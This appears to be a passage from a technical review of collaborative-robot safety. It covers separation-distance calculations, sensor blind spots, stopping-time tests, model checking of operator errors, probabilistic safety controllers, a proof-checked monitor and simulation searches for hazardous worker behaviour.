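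This is hard to reconcile with the duty to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes a worker jogging towards a jammed machine. If the risk assessment finds that people are likely to run at a particular cell, the designer should assume a higher approach speed there, slow the arm, or add a barrier that people have to walk around.

The standard's value of 1.6 metres per second seems sensible for ordinary walking. *A Study in Zucker* (2023), an experiment with people and small service robots, measured participants' free walking speed at 1.3 ± 0.1 metres per second before the trials. The standard's value is 23% above that average. But workers who are late for a shift may walk faster than participants crossing a room in an experiment, and an average doesn't show what share of a factory's workers exceed 1.6 metres per second.

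The value for hands needs a separate check. A worker who grabs at a slipping part can probably exceed 2.0 metres per second for a moment, which a walking test would not show. Depth-camera recordings like those from the RECOLL cell could help if the camera is fast enough to follow a hand. A useful study would measure the share of approaches and reaches above each limit, separately for normal work and for clearing faults.

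### Fixed zones and recomputed distances

The simplest way to apply the formula is to set fixed zones around the robot, like the warning and protective fields in the two cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied.

A fixed zone has to be large enough wherever the arm is. In DGUV's example, the hazard zone is a cylinder that contains everything the robot can reach, and the separation distance starts at its edge. The calculation can then leave out the robot's own travel, because the arm can't leave the cylinder. But the robot also stops for a worker at the left end of the table while the arm is working at the right end, which may be a metre or more farther away.

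The alternative is to recompute the distance continually from where the person and the arm are. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, describe a test cell of this kind at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

1. Laser scanners measure the position and velocity of people, or of anything else that moves in the robot's workspace.
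2. The robot reports its own position and velocity.
3. The safety system calculates the separation distance that these values require.
4. It compares this distance with the actual gap and tells the robot to stop or to restart.

The required distance depends heavily on the arm's speed. With the same illustrative inputs, constant braking strength and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, it is 1.19 metres at full speed, 0.79 metres at half speed and 0.61 metres at quarter speed. A robot that slows as someone approaches can therefore keep working when a fixed protective field would stop it.

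Pupa and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the current gap gives the highest speed at which the arm may move towards the person. Their software slows the arm along its planned path until every link is within this limit. A link moving away from the person doesn't need to slow down. If the arm becomes very slow, the software looks for another path. They tried the method on a real Pilz arm.

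Using the person's measured speed can shorten the distance further, but it is riskier. If the worker is standing still, *S*<sub>h</sub> becomes zero and the required distance falls from 1.19 to 0.55 metres. The worker may then step forward just as the arm swings over. Nobody reaches walking speed instantly, so the real shortfall would be less than 0.64 metres, but the calculation includes no margin for it. Pupa and colleagues assume that a person's speed changes more slowly than the robot's. This is fairly plausible for a person's torso and a light arm that stops in 0.4 seconds, but much less plausible for a hand, or for a heavy robot that takes a second to stop.

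A cautious designer can make use of the person's tracked position while still assuming that they may start walking at 1.6 metres per second at any moment. More elaborate methods calculate a reachable set for each part of the body or predict the person's next movement from recordings.

Tracking also takes time, during which both the person and the robot are moving. In the illustrative case, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres to the required distance. This is a particular problem for neural networks that find people in camera images, because an occasional image may take much longer than average to process. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* says that the distance has to be based on the worst-case processing time and account for hardware faults. A network that is fast on average but occasionally very slow can therefore need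 a larger distance than one that is slower on average but more consistent.

When the whole robot drives around, the hazard moves too. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added a calculation for this, which Pilz summarizes as *S* = *KT* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *S*<sub>M</sub> + *Z*. Here *K* is the person's speed, *T* the total response time, *D*<sub>DS</sub> the new name for the intrusion distance and *Z* a set of supplements for matters such as measuring error and weakening brakes. The machine's own travel is

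*S*<sub>M</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub>*T* − (*d*/2)*t*<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup> + (*a*/2)*t*<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup>

where *v*<sub>0</sub> is its starting speed, *d* its deceleration, *t*<sub>m</sub> the time it spends braking, *a* its possible acceleration and *t*<sub>c</sub> the response time of the safety controls. For an arm that doesn't accelerate, the illustrative inputs give 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 metres, the same as *S*<sub>r</sub> and *S*<sub>s</sub> together. The last term matters for a mobile robot that is just setting off when somebody steps in front of it, since it may still be gaining speed when the sensor detects them.

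### People the sensor misses

All these distances assume that the sensor detects the person at the edge of its field. It may not, if the person goes over or under the field or comes out from behind something.

The designer can fairly easily account for people reaching over the detection zone by raising its top or moving it farther from the robot. In DGUV's example, a sensor that detects arms needs a zone about 2.2 metres high so that reaching over adds nothing to the distance. For the coarser sensors, 1.4 metres is enough because their longer distance already allows for a whole arm.

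A less obvious risk is that someone crawls under a 3D sensor's detection zone. The zone has to stop short of the floor, since measuring errors could otherwise make the sensor register the floor as an intruder. Hauke, Naber and colleagues tested how small this gap has to be in *Unterkriechen und Umgehen dreidimensionaler Schutzräume an Maschinen* (2014). They asked 43 pupils aged 14 to 17 to crawl under a laser field in a school gym, in up to three lanes at once, while a light and a buzzer signalled every failure. The researchers lowered the field from 400 to 200 millimetres in steps of 50.

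Of the 43 pupils, 41 got under a field at 300 millimetres, the greatest height the 2010 edition allowed in industry, without setting it off. At 250 millimetres 29 did, and at 200 only one unusually small pupil did. The team also asked ten adult men to edge sideways between the field and a wall. Nine got through a gap of 300 millimetres, two through 250 and none through 200.

The researchers more or less acknowledged that competitive teenagers on a gym floor crawl better than most factory workers would. Still, a worker who wants to avoid stopping the robot has a motive to try crawling. The pupils crawled at no more than about 0.4 metres per second, a quarter of the standard's walking speed, but moving slowly doesn't make a person safer if the sensor never detects them. The standard's current edition limits the gap to 200 millimetres for sensors that only detect a whole body entering, according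 to DGUV, and allows 300 millimetres in industry only if the risk assessment supports it.

Obstacles can hide people even from a system that tracks them well. If a stack of pallets stood 0.8 metres from the arm in the example cell, someone who stepped out from behind it would already be inside the 1.19 metres that the arm needs at full speed. The safest assumption is that somebody is standing everywhere the scanners can't see, which here would limit the arm to about half speed for as long as the pallets were there. The NIST team ran into this problem, and *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes how they extended their tracking system to monitor hidden areas.

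An overhead sensor has blind spots too. If a worker carries a large panel under it, the panel can hide a colleague below. DGUV therefore extends the detection zone upwards in a cone to the sensor, so that the sensor detects the panel and stops the robot before the panel can hide anyone.

When two people are in the cell, the system has to calculate a distance for each and apply the stricter result, because an arm moving away from one worker may be moving towards the other. Ankle-height scanners, which the NIST engineer Joe Falco describes in Tech Briefs' *How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators*, can also miss the second person if the first one's legs block the view.

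The most dangerous moment may come when one of the two people leaves the cell. If the tracker has merged them into one person, it may register the cell as empty and restart the robot. ISO requires further measures against an unexpected restart where a person can stand entirely inside the safeguarded space. A common measure is a reset button outside the space, placed where the person pressing it can see whether anyone is still inside.

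### Measuring the stop on the real machine

The formula requires the robot's stopping time in the finished cell, with its gripper and load, which may differ from the time on the data sheet. The European project COVR published a test for this, *Maintain safe distance*, which uses a cell laid out like the example cell, where a worker steps in to pick up a dropped part.

Where the worker would enter, the tester places a wire encoder, which measures distance with a thin cable on a spring-loaded reel. The tester attaches the cable's free end to the part of the robot that comes closest. A small actuator, instead of a person, triggers the scanner on command, and the equipment records the robot's position at least a thousand times a second.

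1. The tester installs the final program, the real tools and the real workpieces, and lets the robot warm up for an hour.
2. The robot runs through its movement once without interruption, so that the tester has a record of its speed along the path.
3. The tester repeats the movement and triggers a stop at different points. Nobody can tell beforehand which point is the worst, so a coarse search comes first and a finer one follows around the longest stops.
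4. For each stop, the tester measures the time from the trigger to standstill, *T*<sub>PE</sub>, and the position where the robot came to rest.
5. The tester calculates *S*<sub>D</sub> = *C* + *Z*<sub>D</sub> + 1.6 × *T*<sub>PE</sub>, the distance the person still needs, and adds it to the resting position.

The cell passes if the result is no farther out than the point where the scanner triggers. The measured resting position already includes the robot's own travel, so the tester doesn't add it again.

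COVR recommends repeating each test ten times. In its sample results, the scanner triggers at 1.85 metres. In the first run, the robot stops in 0.49 seconds and needs 1.844 metres, so it passes by 6 millimetres. In the second, it takes 0.53 seconds and needs 1.898 metres, so it fails. A tester who stopped after the first run would have approved the cell. Pilz likewise advises using the highest of ten measurements. After a failure, the designer can move the sensor's trigger point farther out or slow the arm, and then has to test again.

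The test is good evidence about the brakes, the controls and the program, but it does not measure how fast people move, because the tester multiplies by a fixed 1.6. It is also weak evidence about detection, because the actuator is meant to trigger the scanner reliably, and a worker in dark trousers who approaches at an angle may be harder to detect.

The results can also go out of date. ISO warned in the 2010 edition that stopping times can get longer over a machine's life and recommended regular checks or brake monitoring. COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program. This is a serious difficulty for a learned controller, which may never repeat the movement that the tester measured. For robots whose path, speed or load varies, COVR advises testing a grid of positions, directions, speeds and loads, and automating the tests if the grid gets too large. If the safety system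 doesn't monitor the robot's speed, the tests have to use the fastest speed the robot can reach, even if the program sets a lower one.

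## Checking the cell's safety logic against operator errors

A cell can pass every stopping test and still start up with someone inside. The tests show that the arm stops in time after the safety system sends a stop signal. The system's logic determines when that signal is sent and when the arm can restart, and a worker who does things in the wrong order can defeat this logic even when every brake and scanner works. In the RECOLL recordings, for example, a robot started too early because a worker had confirmed an action before doing it.

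*Model checking* can find such faults before anyone builds the cell. An engineer describes the robot, its safeguards and the operator as a set of states, with rules for how one state can lead to another. A program then checks every possible sequence of states, or *run*, against the safety requirements.

### A fault in a six-state model

In a cut-down model of the example cell, the worker is outside, in the approach that the scanner sweeps, or in a corner beside the table that the beam doesn't reach. The arm is moving or stopped, so there are six states. Suppose the safety logic stops the arm when the scanner detects someone and restarts it when the scanner no longer does. The requirement is that the arm never moves while the worker is inside. The checker finds this run:

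1. The worker is outside and the arm is moving.
2. The worker enters the approach, and the arm stops.
3. The worker steps into the corner.
4. The scanner detects nobody, so the arm restarts next to the worker.

A run that breaks the requirement is a *counterexample*, and shows the engineer what to fix. A tester who always walked in and straight out would never have found this one. The model treats the stop in step 2 as instantaneous, which is acceptable only if the separation distance is right.

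If the engineer extends the model with a second worker and a reset button outside the cell, the checker finds a new counterexample in which the second worker presses the button without looking in the corner.

A person can check six states by hand, but the number of states multiplies with each part added to the cell. Ten parts with four states each give about a million combinations, so practical models have to be coarse.

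### An operator who can go wrong at any moment

Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2016), in *SAFER-HRC*, introduced a model-checking method for cells that people share with robots. Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification*, describe it in full:

1. The engineer divides the workspace into regions and notes which of them the robot can reach and where a solid object could trap a person. Speeds and forces take only four values, from none to high.
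2. The engineer breaks the job into actions for the robot and the operator, each with conditions for starting and finishing. The robot starts an action as soon as its conditions hold. The operator may start at any moment up to a time limit, or not at all.
3. The model registers a possible contact when a moving part of the robot and a part of the operator's body are in the same region. It distinguishes trapping from a blow that the person can recoil from.
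4. The model scores the risk of each hazard.
5. The checker looks for a run in which a high risk has no adequate safeguard.
6. The engineer studies the counterexample, adds a safeguard to the model and runs the check again.

The risk score combines the severity of the injury with the sum of three other scores, for exposure, probability and difficulty of avoidance. People in a shared cell are near the robot all the time, so exposure gets the maximum of 5. Difficulty of avoidance also gets 5 until the engineer adds training or warnings, and probability starts at 2 or more. The sum is then at least 12, and since moving machinery has a high default severity, the risk is usually unacceptable. Most contacts therefore need a safeguard before the model can pass.

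If *τ* is the highest tolerable risk, the requirement for every hazard and every time step *t* is:

risk(*t*) ≤ *τ*, or a safeguard is active at *t* and risk(*t* + 1) ≤ *τ*

The checking program, Zot, takes a logical formula for everything the cell can do and adds the statement that the requirement fails at some point. If both can be true together, Zot returns a run that breaks the requirement. If they can't, no such run exists within the chosen time horizon.

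The method originally covered only some operator errors, mainly late and omitted actions. Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics*, added most of the rest of Hollnagel's list. They treat a reversal as one action done early and another done late. They also added errors of place, such as leaving a safe spot, and of quality, such as failing to tighten a part. The checker can insert any of these errors at any moment, without needing a model of why the operator made it.

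The researchers capped the number of errors at four in a job of about twenty actions. A higher cap makes the check slower and can produce many false alarms.

### What the checker found in two industrial cells

Askarpour and colleagues tried the extended model on two industrial cells. In one, a light arm loads workpieces onto the pallet of a machine tool and an operator screws them down. The checker found a run in which the operator inspects a part at the wrong time, as the arm approaches the pallet. In another run, the operator wanders into an area where the arm often moves and could trap them.

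The other cell has an arm on a mobile base that drives between several workstations. Two operators swap posts and help each other, and other employees walk through the aisle. In one run, an operator stops the robot to inspect a pallet but sends the resume signal at time step 3, while still walking towards it. The hazard appears at step 8, when the robot's arm moves towards the operator's head or arms. An analyst who considered each action separately could easily miss this hazard, because pressing "resume" is harmless at step 3.

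Vicentini and colleagues divided the mobile robot's cell into 69 locations, and the checker found 27 different hazards, which occurred 60 times in total. Impacts made up 73% of the hazards. Engineers can often predict trapping from the layout, but an impact can happen anywhere along the robot's path. Unintended behaviour by the operators accounted for 45% of the hazards. Each round of checking took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, though building the model took several days.

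To compare the method with manual assessment, the researchers asked three groups in 2019 to analyse one scenario by hand. The researchers consider the method more complete than an average manual assessment. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many of the 27 hazards a good analyst would have missed.

A successful re-check shows only that each high risk has a safeguard assigned to it. The model assumes that every safeguard works, so when the engineer adds a force limit, the force becomes "low" by definition. Someone still has to measure whether the real robot's force is low enough. The result also covers only the listed actions, up to four errors, and runs of 40 time steps in one cell and 60 in the other.

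### Choosing a safety controller with probabilities

SAFER-HRC models the operator as *nondeterministic*, meaning that the checker tries every permitted choice without assigning probabilities. It therefore treats common and very rare mistakes alike. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* argues for adding probabilities because a cheaper safeguard may be enough when a dangerous action is extremely rare and the safeguard against it is very expensive.

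Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, used probabilities to design the safety logic. They modelled a cell at a UK company in which an operator exchanges workpieces with a robot arm that serves a spot welder. A range finder and a light barrier triggered an emergency stop when someone came too close. The researchers wanted a controller that could choose a milder response where that was safe and then get the cell working again.

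Their model is a *Markov decision process*. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Three of the probabilities matter most for safety:

- There is a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell knowing that the robot and the welder are active.
- There is a 5% chance that the range finder misses the operator who enters.
- There is a 20% chance of an accident if the operator is close to the active welder and the controller doesn't detect it or reacts too late.

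Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that they had to guess because they could not collect data from an industrial application. A later version of the work, *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022), suggests inferring accident probabilities from observations, experiments or accident statistics. Good data on human error are harder to find. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* notes that recordings from phones and cameras may show a person crossing a small workspace but not handing an object to a gripper.

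To build a controller, the engineer lists the possible responses to each hazard. In the 2022 version, the options when someone comes close to the active welder include switching everything off, holding the arm still with its power on, and letting the operator guide the arm by hand. The engineer scores each option for disruption, nuisance and effort, and these scores are also estimates. For example, switching everything off gets 9 for disruption, and holding the arm still gets 7.5.

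A *policy* specifies which action to take in every state. The software searches for the policy that best meets a chosen goal, such as maximizing productivity while keeping risk below a limit. It can then check that the controller responds to each hazard, lets work resume, and keeps the probability of an accident below a threshold.

In 2020 the researchers built seven models of the cell, adding one hazard or accident type at a time, and the largest had about 21,700 states. They calculated the probability that the cell returns to a safe state without an accident. In the largest model, this probability averaged 0.72 under a policy that put productivity first, and from some states an accident was certain. Under a policy that optimized the controller's own actions, the probability was 1 from every unsafe state in six of the seven models.

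That perfect score is weaker than it sounds because the calculation starts from states in which the controller has already sensed a hazard, leaving out entries that the range finder misses. Gleirscher and Calinescu also explain that a policy that rewards only the controller's actions avoids states where the controller and the operator compete to act first. This assumes that the controller is faster than a person, which is usually true but needs testing on the real cell.

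The software also makes any choices the model leaves open to the operator. If it picks ones that help the controller meet its goal, the policy is safe only when the operator cooperates. The researchers reduced the number of open choices and argued that trained operators make mistakes but don't act maliciously. They also planned to try game theory, which doesn't assume that the operator's choices serve the controller's goal.

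The 2020 work did not include tests on the real cell. In the 2022 version, the controller can act after every event, and software translates the chosen policy into code. Covid restrictions limited access to the equipment, so the team tested the code in a *digital twin*, a simulation that can exchange data with the real machines. The team varied where the operator stood and when they entered. Gleirscher and colleagues report better productivity and high levels of freedom from accidents.

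### How much a wrong probability matters

A small calculation for the example cell shows how far a guess can shift the result. Suppose an operator enters the forbidden area with probability *p* in each cycle, the scanner misses an entry with probability *q*, and the arm is moving dangerously for a fraction *f* of the time. If these are independent, the probability of a hazard in one cycle is

*h* = *pqf*

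A hazard here means that someone is in the area undetected while the arm is moving dangerously, whether or not anyone is injured. With the invented values *p* = 0.01, *q* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.1, *h* is one in a million. At 60 cycles an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the cell runs 120,000 cycles a year and has 0.12 hazards a year, or about one every eight years.

If the true *p* is ten times higher than assumed, the rate is too. Wrongly assuming independence can throw the rate off by about as much. For example, if a worker usually steps in because a part has slipped, and parts usually slip while the arm is swinging, the arm may be moving dangerously during 80% of entries even though it does so only 10% of the time. The calculation then has to use 0.8 instead of *f*.

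| Assumption about the worker | Entries per cycle | Arm dangerous at entry | Hazards per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.01 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Enters ten times as often | 0.1 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Enters mostly at bad moments | 0.01 | 80% | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.1 | 80% | 9.6 |
| Enters every cycle at the worst moment | 1 | 100% | 120 |

The correlation can also make entry safer. If people go in only when the arm has jammed and is standing still, the hazard rate as they enter is close to zero, and the danger comes when the arm restarts. A designer who doesn't know when people enter can assume that the arm is always dangerous when they do. This gives 1.2 hazards a year at the original *p*, the highest rate that any correlation between entry and danger can produce.

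Measuring *p* is fairly easy. A thousand cycles take about 17 hours, and if the designer counts ten entries in that time, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. *q* is much harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the scanner misses no more than one entry in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 entries without a miss. At 0.6 entries an hour, that takes 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Testers could walk in 3,000 times much sooner, but the result would hold only for the way testers walk in.

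The average also doesn't show how risk is divided among workers. If the scanner misses mainly one worker in dark trousers, the cell's hazard rate may look acceptable even though that worker faces nearly all the risk.

### Possible errors and probable errors

A nondeterministic check of the same cell doesn't use *p*. If the scanner works, the check can show that no listed sequence of mistakes puts a worker next to a moving arm. That result holds even if workers make those mistakes ten times as often as expected, so it is good evidence about the restart logic, where one missing condition can lead to an injury.

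Model checking is much less useful for imperfect equipment. Once the model allows the scanner to miss a person, the checker finds a run that leads to harm, whether the scanner misses one entry in ten or one in a billion. A design passes only if the arm is harmless even to an undetected person. SAFER-HRC avoids this problem by assuming that safeguards work, so engineers must assess the equipment's reliability separately.

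A probabilistic model can calculate whether a better scanner or a slower arm would reduce the hazard rate more. But a single low number can hide a guess about how people behave, and that guess may stop being true when the design changes. In the RECOLL cell, unnecessary stops gave workers a reason to walk in, so a controller that stops less often might lower *p*. It might equally raise *p* if workers learn that they can enter without stopping the arm. A comparison that uses the same 10% for every candidate controller leaves out both effects.

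Engineers can combine the approaches. The last row of the table, for example, keeps the scanner's miss probability but lets the worker choose the worst action every time. The resulting 120 hazards a year is a useful upper limit for any worker who enters at most once a cycle, provided that *q* is right for that worker too, but it is far too pessimistic as a forecast. Vicentini and colleagues suggest another combination, in which the checker first finds the hazards without probabilities and the engineer then estimates how likely each one is. This seems the better order, because a poor estimate can then give a hazard the wrong priority but can't remove it from the list.

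### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

Model checkers check a description of the safety logic, and a programmer may still make a mistake when turning that description into software. In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) avoids this problem by writing a safety monitor in Lean 4, a language in which the same definitions can run as a program and be used in computer-checked proofs.

The monitor compares the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the contact force with preset limits. It also takes in whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. From these it assigns one of four risk levels, each with a fixed response:

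| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main properties for every combination of inputs and limits. The monitor always chooses a response that the safety policy permits for the risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the level is "safe". It also always picks the least restrictive permitted response, so it never orders a protective stop where slowing down is enough. A supporting proof shows that an additional violation, such as excessive force, can never lower the risk level.

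Rashid also ran the monitor on seven scenarios for an assembly job, from an empty cell to an emergency, and it gave the expected response in each.

The monitor has only four levels and a fixed response to each, so a careful reader could confirm most of these properties by inspection. The proofs are more useful for catching later mistakes, because Lean will reject a proof if someone edits the code and breaks the property it covers. They would also be more useful for a monitor with many more rules.

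The proofs cover every input, so they don't depend on how often people make mistakes. But they assume that the inputs are correct and the limits suitable. The monitor doesn't take the person's speed as an input, so the distance limits have to allow for it. If the designer set them for someone walking, the monitor may classify a runner as "safe" until it is too late to stop the arm, even though all three properties still hold.

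A missed person causes the same problem. In Rashid's first scenario nobody is present, and the monitor correctly lets the robot continue. It would do the same if a worker stood in the example cell's blind corner and the scanner didn't detect them. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, and the proofs don't cover timing or sequences of events, so they don't rule out the restart that the six-state model exposed. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to live sensors or a physical robot, and plans to add reasoning about time and uncertainty.

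## Searching in simulation for human behaviour that leads to harm

A model checker works with coarse regions and speeds, so it can't show whether a worker could reach round the end of a fence and touch the robot. A 3D simulation can, because it includes the shape of the cell, the length of the worker's arm and the time the robot takes to stop. But each run covers only one way of behaving, and engineers don't have time to simulate them all. If they simulate only workers who follow the job instructions, they will mostly confirm that the cell is safe for the behaviour they designed it for.

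### A six-step job with 4,096 versions

Huck and colleagues show how quickly the number of possible behaviours grows. In their simulated workflow, a worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. The worker walks to a store, picks up a part, waits for the vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down in front of the arm and waits again. Each of the six steps could be any of four actions (walk, pick up, wait or put down), which gives 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 sequences. The worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of the part's position on the table can also vary. With only five values for each, there are 512,000 behaviours to simulate.

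In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) needed about five hours on a laptop to run another simulated robot cell 1,000 times. At that rate, 512,000 runs would take roughly 107 days.

Huck and colleagues narrow the search in four steps:

1. A script discards every sequence that breaks the rules of the workflow, which leaves 266 of the 4,096.
2. The program sorts these by their distance from the intended sequence. The distance is the smallest number of basic errors (insertions, omissions, substitutions and reversals) that turns one sequence into the other. Swapping the last two steps gives a distance of one. Sequences with few errors come first because workers are more likely to make one mistake than three.
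3. The program simulates the sequences in this order, with normal walking speed and placement, and records the highest risk score in each run.
4. It takes the sequences with the highest scores and varies the walking speed and placement to push the risk up further, with a limited number of attempts for each.

The risk score *r* depends on the robot's speed, its distance *d* from the person in metres, and the estimated contact force *F*:

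- *r* = 0 if the robot is slower than a set speed, typically 0.25 metres per second
- *r* = *e*<sup>−*d*</sup> if it is faster but isn't touching the person
- *r* = 1 + *F*/*F*<sub>max</sub> if it is faster and touches the person, where *F*<sub>max</sub> is the force limit for that part of the body

A fast robot one metre away scores 0.37, and one 10 centimetres away scores 0.90. A near miss scores higher than a distant pass, so the search can move towards a collision before it has found one. The researchers counted a sequence as hazardous if its score exceeded 1.7, meaning a contact force above 70% of the limit. One weakness is that a slow arm always scores zero, even if it is pressing a worker against a fixed pole.

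Even after the first step, trying all 125 combinations of speed and placement for each of the 266 sequences would take 33,250 runs, or about a week on the laptop. A team could do that once, but probably not after every change to the layout.

### What the guided search gained

The researchers built flaws into the cell so that both the arm and the vehicle could hit a worker who strayed from the task. They ran each kind of search ten times. The table gives the average number of hazardous sequences found, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

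| Search | 500 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.7 (24–29) | 17.2 (9–24) |
| Strict priority, riskiest sequences first | 34.0 (30–38) | 16.9 (14–19) |
| Probabilistic, riskier sequences more often | 23.7 (21–27) | 11.9 (10–16) |

With 500 runs, the worst strict-priority search still beat the best random one. With 300 runs, this advantage disappeared, probably because fewer runs were available for the third and fourth steps. The researchers reserved up to 60% of the runs for the third step, so a budget of 500 was enough to simulate all 266 sequences and left 234 runs for the fourth. A budget of 300 covered only 180 sequences and left 120 runs. However, the hazardous sequences that strict-priority search found with 300 runs were closer to the intended one, at an average of 2.6 errors away compared with 3.0 for random search. These hazards are more useful to know about if workers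 make single errors more often than triple ones.

The figure of 34 is the number of hazardous sequences, not design faults. One badly placed sensor could cause many of these sequences, so an engineer still has to sort them by cause.

### A virtual worker that provokes collisions

The workflow search assumes that the worker is at least trying to do the job, but an earlier method does not. In Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, a program steers a simulated person around the cell and is rewarded for putting that person in danger. It chooses from 36 movements, which combine six ways of walking or standing still with six postures such as bending forward. An attempt consists of eight movements of 0.2 seconds each, so there are 36<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.8 trillion, possible attempts, of which each search could make 320. The program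 doesn't plan arm movements, but when the robot is close, the program checks whether any position of the person's arm would touch the robot.

The program uses *tree search*, which records the movements it has tried as a branching tree. At each branching point *s*, it either tries a new movement or repeats the known movement *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(*N*(*s*)/*N*(*s*, *a*))

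*Q* is the average reward after that movement, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the branching point, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has chosen that movement there, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours movements that have led to danger before, and the second favours those that the program has rarely tried. The program receives a reward for a collision that could exceed the force limit and a penalty for an attempt without one. The penalty is smaller if the person finished close to danger.

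The researchers tested the method on six simulated cells with one planted flaw each. People who had not worked on the method designed the cells, to avoid making the flaws too easy to find. Tree search and random search were each run ten times per cell. Tree search missed the flaw in one of its 60 runs, and random search missed it in seven.

Two of the flaws illustrate forbidden entry. In one cell, the robot had fences on three sides, an open front, and a floor mat that stopped the robot when someone stepped on it. The mat was too narrow, so the virtual worker walked round it and reached behind the fence. Tree search found this flaw in nine of ten searches and random search in six. Another cell had two robots working side by side, each with its own laser scanner field. Stepping into one field stopped only that robot, and from there the worker could reach the other, which was still running.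 Tree search found this flaw every time, after 69 attempts on average, while random search missed it twice and averaged 174 attempts.

In both cells the sensors worked as specified, but the worker was somewhere the designer hadn't allowed for. A real worker who leans round the fence for a dropped part would be in the same place as the virtual worker, whose movements were chosen to cause a collision.

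*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) reports a similar result from an earlier proof of concept. It used 30 movements and three flawed versions of one cell. Random search found the flaw in 14 of 30 searches, and two versions of tree search found it in 28 and 29.

These results are encouraging for cells with one planted flaw and a well-chosen starting point. Eight movements last only 1.6 seconds, in which the 2021 virtual worker can walk about 2.5 metres. That is too little time for a hazard that develops slowly, such as when a worker waits for the arm to stop, goes in to clear a jam and is still there when the arm restarts.

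Tree search can also get stuck at a *local optimum*, a solution that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. In its one miss, the program had found a way for the simulated person to touch the robot below the force limit, which earned a fairly good score, and it kept trying variations of that instead of looking for more harmful behaviour.

One remedy is to search for many different failures at once. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a search that keeps an archive with a slot for each kind of situation, such as a particular distance between two objects and amount of noise in the person's inputs. The program looks for a bad failure in every slot, even after it finds one elsewhere. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues extended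 this to a person and a robot sharing a workspace. They saved time by using models to predict how the person and robot would behave, so the full simulator didn't have to evaluate every candidate. They also reproduced failures from the search in real interactions, which is stronger evidence than simulation alone.

### When to stop testing

A search may stop finding hazards because none remain, or because it hasn't tested the situations where they occur. Computer chip designers face a similar problem, so they measure *coverage*, the share of requirements, code or situations that their tests have exercised. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to robots that work with people. Its test system has four parts: a generator that creates tests, a driver that runs them in the simulator, a checker that detects violated requirements, and a collector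 that records coverage. When the collector shows a gap, engineers write tests to fill it, or find out whether the robot's code, the requirement or the test system is at fault.

They tried it on a humanoid torso that hands an object to a person. The person has to give two voice signals, hold the object, keep a hand near it and look at it, and only then should the robot let go. In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), the team compared three ways of generating tests:

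- **Random:** in 100 tests the simulated person acted in any order.
- **Constrained:** in another 100 the person always started the robot properly and then acted at random.
- **Model-based:** a model checker worked out four tests, each aimed at a particular requirement.

The simulated person never did everything needed to receive the object in the 200 random and constrained tests, so those tests never checked whether the robot would let go. The four model-based tests triggered every check, and in one of them the robot hit the person at more than 0.25 metres per second. But in two of the random tests, the gripper closed while the person's hand was within 5 centimetres of it, which neither the constrained tests nor the more efficient model-based tests found.

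The team also listed 33 combinations of what the person and the robot might do, 13 of which should be impossible if the code is correct. The tests reached the other 20 and none of the 13. That is a reasonable point to stop testing for this list, but the list doesn't include a colleague who reaches in for the same object.

Code coverage has a similar blind spot. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, gave the example of a delivery robot with no plan for snow. Tests can run every line of its code without revealing the problem, because no line deals with snow. They proposed measuring *situation coverage*, the share of relevant outside situations that the tests include, such as types of terrain, obstacles and people, and combinations of these. For the example cell, each situation might combine a worker's posture and point of entry with the stage of the arm's cycle. The measure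 assumes that the robot behaves the same way in all situations counted as equivalent. If one crouching worker represents all of them, the tests may not include one whose dark clothes the camera can't distinguish from the floor.

The evidence that situation coverage helps find faults is weak so far. Lesage and Alexander simulated 6,000 configurations of a spot-welding cell with six kinds of search. All six triggered every hazardous event on the list, and the guided searches covered almost exactly the same combinations as random search. The simulated cell was so hazardous that this was hardly a fair test, as Lesage and Alexander more or less acknowledge. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) also found little difference, with a very slight advantage for coverage.

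The welding-cell simulation was more useful for checking the earlier hazard analysis. The researchers expected a hazard only after one of the unsafe actions in that analysis, but some runs had a hazard without any such action. In other runs, the arm reached out of the cell and hit the operator.

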